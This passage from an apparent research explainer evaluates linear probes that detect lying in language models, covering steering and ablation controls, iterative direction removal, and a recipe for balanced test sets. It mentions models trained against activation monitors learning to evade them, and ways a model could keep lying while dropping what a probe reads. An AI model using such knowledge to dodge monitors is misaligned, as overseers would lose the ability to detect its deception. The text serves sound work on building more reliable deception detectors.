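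The probe's name also needs care. Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts from Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. Whatever the probe detects must therefore be recoverable from the transcript. It may be useful for auditing, but it cannot detect information that was present in Gemini's activations and absent from the transcript.

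A probe's threshold can be wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96 percent of lies at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 percent. The mistake could not have shown up in the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

### Does the network use what the probe reads?

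All the tests so far check what information the activations contain. Steering and ablation test whether the network uses that information. Steering adds the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes, and ablation removes it. Both need a comparison with random directions, because disturbing a network in any direction can change its output.

#### Steering

Luikham took scenarios in which the 70-billion-parameter model had made something up, and steered it away from fabrication. Steering with a direction derived from instructed lies made 97 percent of the answers honest, and one derived from spontaneous lies made 86 percent honest, which match 28 and 25 answers out of 29. Six random directions of the same size averaged 35 percent, perhaps because any disturbance can change a borderline answer. Without that control, a useless direction could have appeared to prevent about a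 third of the fabrications.

The most effective steering directions came from the end of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous lies. The best probes mostly read the answer itself.

Jayabahu found a similar mismatch in a version of Gemma instructed to deceive rivals. With the secret bit at 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 37 to 52 percent when steering along the mixed-trained probe's direction. It ranged from 16 to 93 percent when steering along the ally-trained probe's direction, although that probe was far worse at reading the truth. Since steering pushes every answer the same way, even a large effect may only mean that the model became more inclined to answer "1".

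#### Why removing one direction is not enough

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing a probe's direction usually leaves the information in the model. The change in performance after removal therefore doesn't establish whether the model needed that information, though researchers often take a large drop as evidence that it did and no drop as evidence that it did not.

Suppose a network stores a value y twice, so that its activations are (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the rest of the network uses the first number, performance collapses even though y is still available, but if it uses the second, performance stays the same even though the network depends on y.

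Jiang found this pattern in small networks that track a running quantity, such as whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. In one network, the probe's accuracy was 0.987 before its direction was ablated and 0.988 after refitting. Refitting takes little time and shows whether an ablation removed anything.

A better test removes the information as completely as linear probes can measure:

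1. Train a probe, remove its direction, and train a new probe on what remains. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance.
2. Remove all of those directions from the running network together, and measure the loss in performance.
3. Remove the same number of random directions and compare the losses.

On two of Jiang's tasks, removing one direction caused a loss of at most 4.9 percent, even though the networks depended on the information. Removing the whole set of directions eliminated 78 to 98 percent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 4 percent.

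Comparing against random sets matters most when the set of removed dimensions is large. On a task that tracks nested brackets, Jiang removed 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions, and removing random sets of that size reduced performance by 31 to 64 percent. The test covers only information that a linear probe can read, so a network may keep using the same information in another form. Jiang did not test safety probes, but the two-number example applies to any linear probe.

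### Does a monitor need to read something the model uses?

A deception probe that detects only a reliable side effect of lying may still be worth using, just as a smoke alarm is useful without measuring what feeds the fire. Cooney and colleagues call this aim the "weak hope", in which a detector is one of several auditing tools and only needs to correlate with misbehaviour. Luikham's results also suggest that requiring a strong steering effect could exclude good detectors, since the best places to read from the model differed from the best places to steer it.

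Causal evidence matters more when the correlation between the probe's output and lying might break. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained against a monitor of their activations learned to evade it. If a probe reads only a side effect of lying, a model could lose that side effect without changing how it lies. Evasion is less likely if the model uses the direction the probe reads, but it is still possible, because a network that stores information in several directions can stop using that one.

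Causal evidence is also more relevant to what Cooney and colleagues call the strong hope, that a detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal, with 95 percent probability". For that claim, it matters whether the state the probe reads works as a belief, guiding the model's behavior in many situations.

For a monitor that only sends suspicious conversations to a person, causal tests seem less important than recall on realistic lies. Causal tests also can't establish that a probe reads the property it is named for. In Jayabahu's steering experiment, the ally-trained probe had the larger effect on the answers, so choosing by causal effect would have favored the probe that was worse at reading the truth. Whatever a monitor is for, its developers still need test cases that contain either lying or a property the probe is likely to read instead, but not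 both.

### Building a set that separates the labels

The simplest such set has four kinds of example. Here the question is whether Paris is the capital of France:

| | Told to answer truthfully | Told to answer falsely |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | "Yes" | "Yes", against the instruction |
| False answer | "No", against the instruction | "No" |

A model that always obeys fills only the top-left and bottom-right cells. If all four cells are the same size, a probe that reads only the instruction detects false answers with an AUROC of 0.5. So does a probe that reads only compliance, because half of the false answers obey the instruction and half break it.

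1. **List the rivals.** Write down the property in the probe's name and everything that usually accompanies it in the training data. For lying, the list might include the instruction, compliance, likelihood, a persona's beliefs and the choice of output symbol.

2. **Fill the missing cells.** Six yes-or-no labels have 64 combinations, so it is usually easier to build a separate test set for each rival, as von Klinski and colleagues did. Theirs had 100 or 200 examples of each class. Models rarely produce some combinations, so the tester may have to insert the answer. Include answers the model chose itself wherever possible.

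3. **Check every label.** Ask each question several times under a neutral prompt and drop those the model gets wrong, since a mistake is not a lie. Label an answer by its content, not by the instruction. If a language model does the labelling, have people check a sample. In Luikham's study, a person and the automatic judge agreed on 85 percent of fabrications and 82 percent of omissions.

4. **Check that the rival really opposes the truth.** For likelihood, calculate the probability of both answers. In von Klinski and colleagues' set, the false answer was more likely in every pair.

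5. **Split by question.** Keep all versions of a question on the same side of the split between training and test data. Reserve some topics, and at least one rival, for the test alone.

6. **Train a deliberately wrong probe.** Using the four-cell training data, fit a probe to the instruction instead of the truth of the answer. On the balanced test set, it should have an AUROC of about 0.5 for false answers. A score well above that means that the instruction still gives away the label.

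7. **Score each column separately.** Among examples with an instruction to lie, measure how well the real probe separates true answers from false ones, then do the same for examples with an instruction to be truthful. An average over both columns can hide a failure in one.

8. **Freeze the probe and test it on spontaneous lies.** Report the share caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, as in the tests of failure prediction. Include honest answers that look like the lies, such as a true denial next to a false one.
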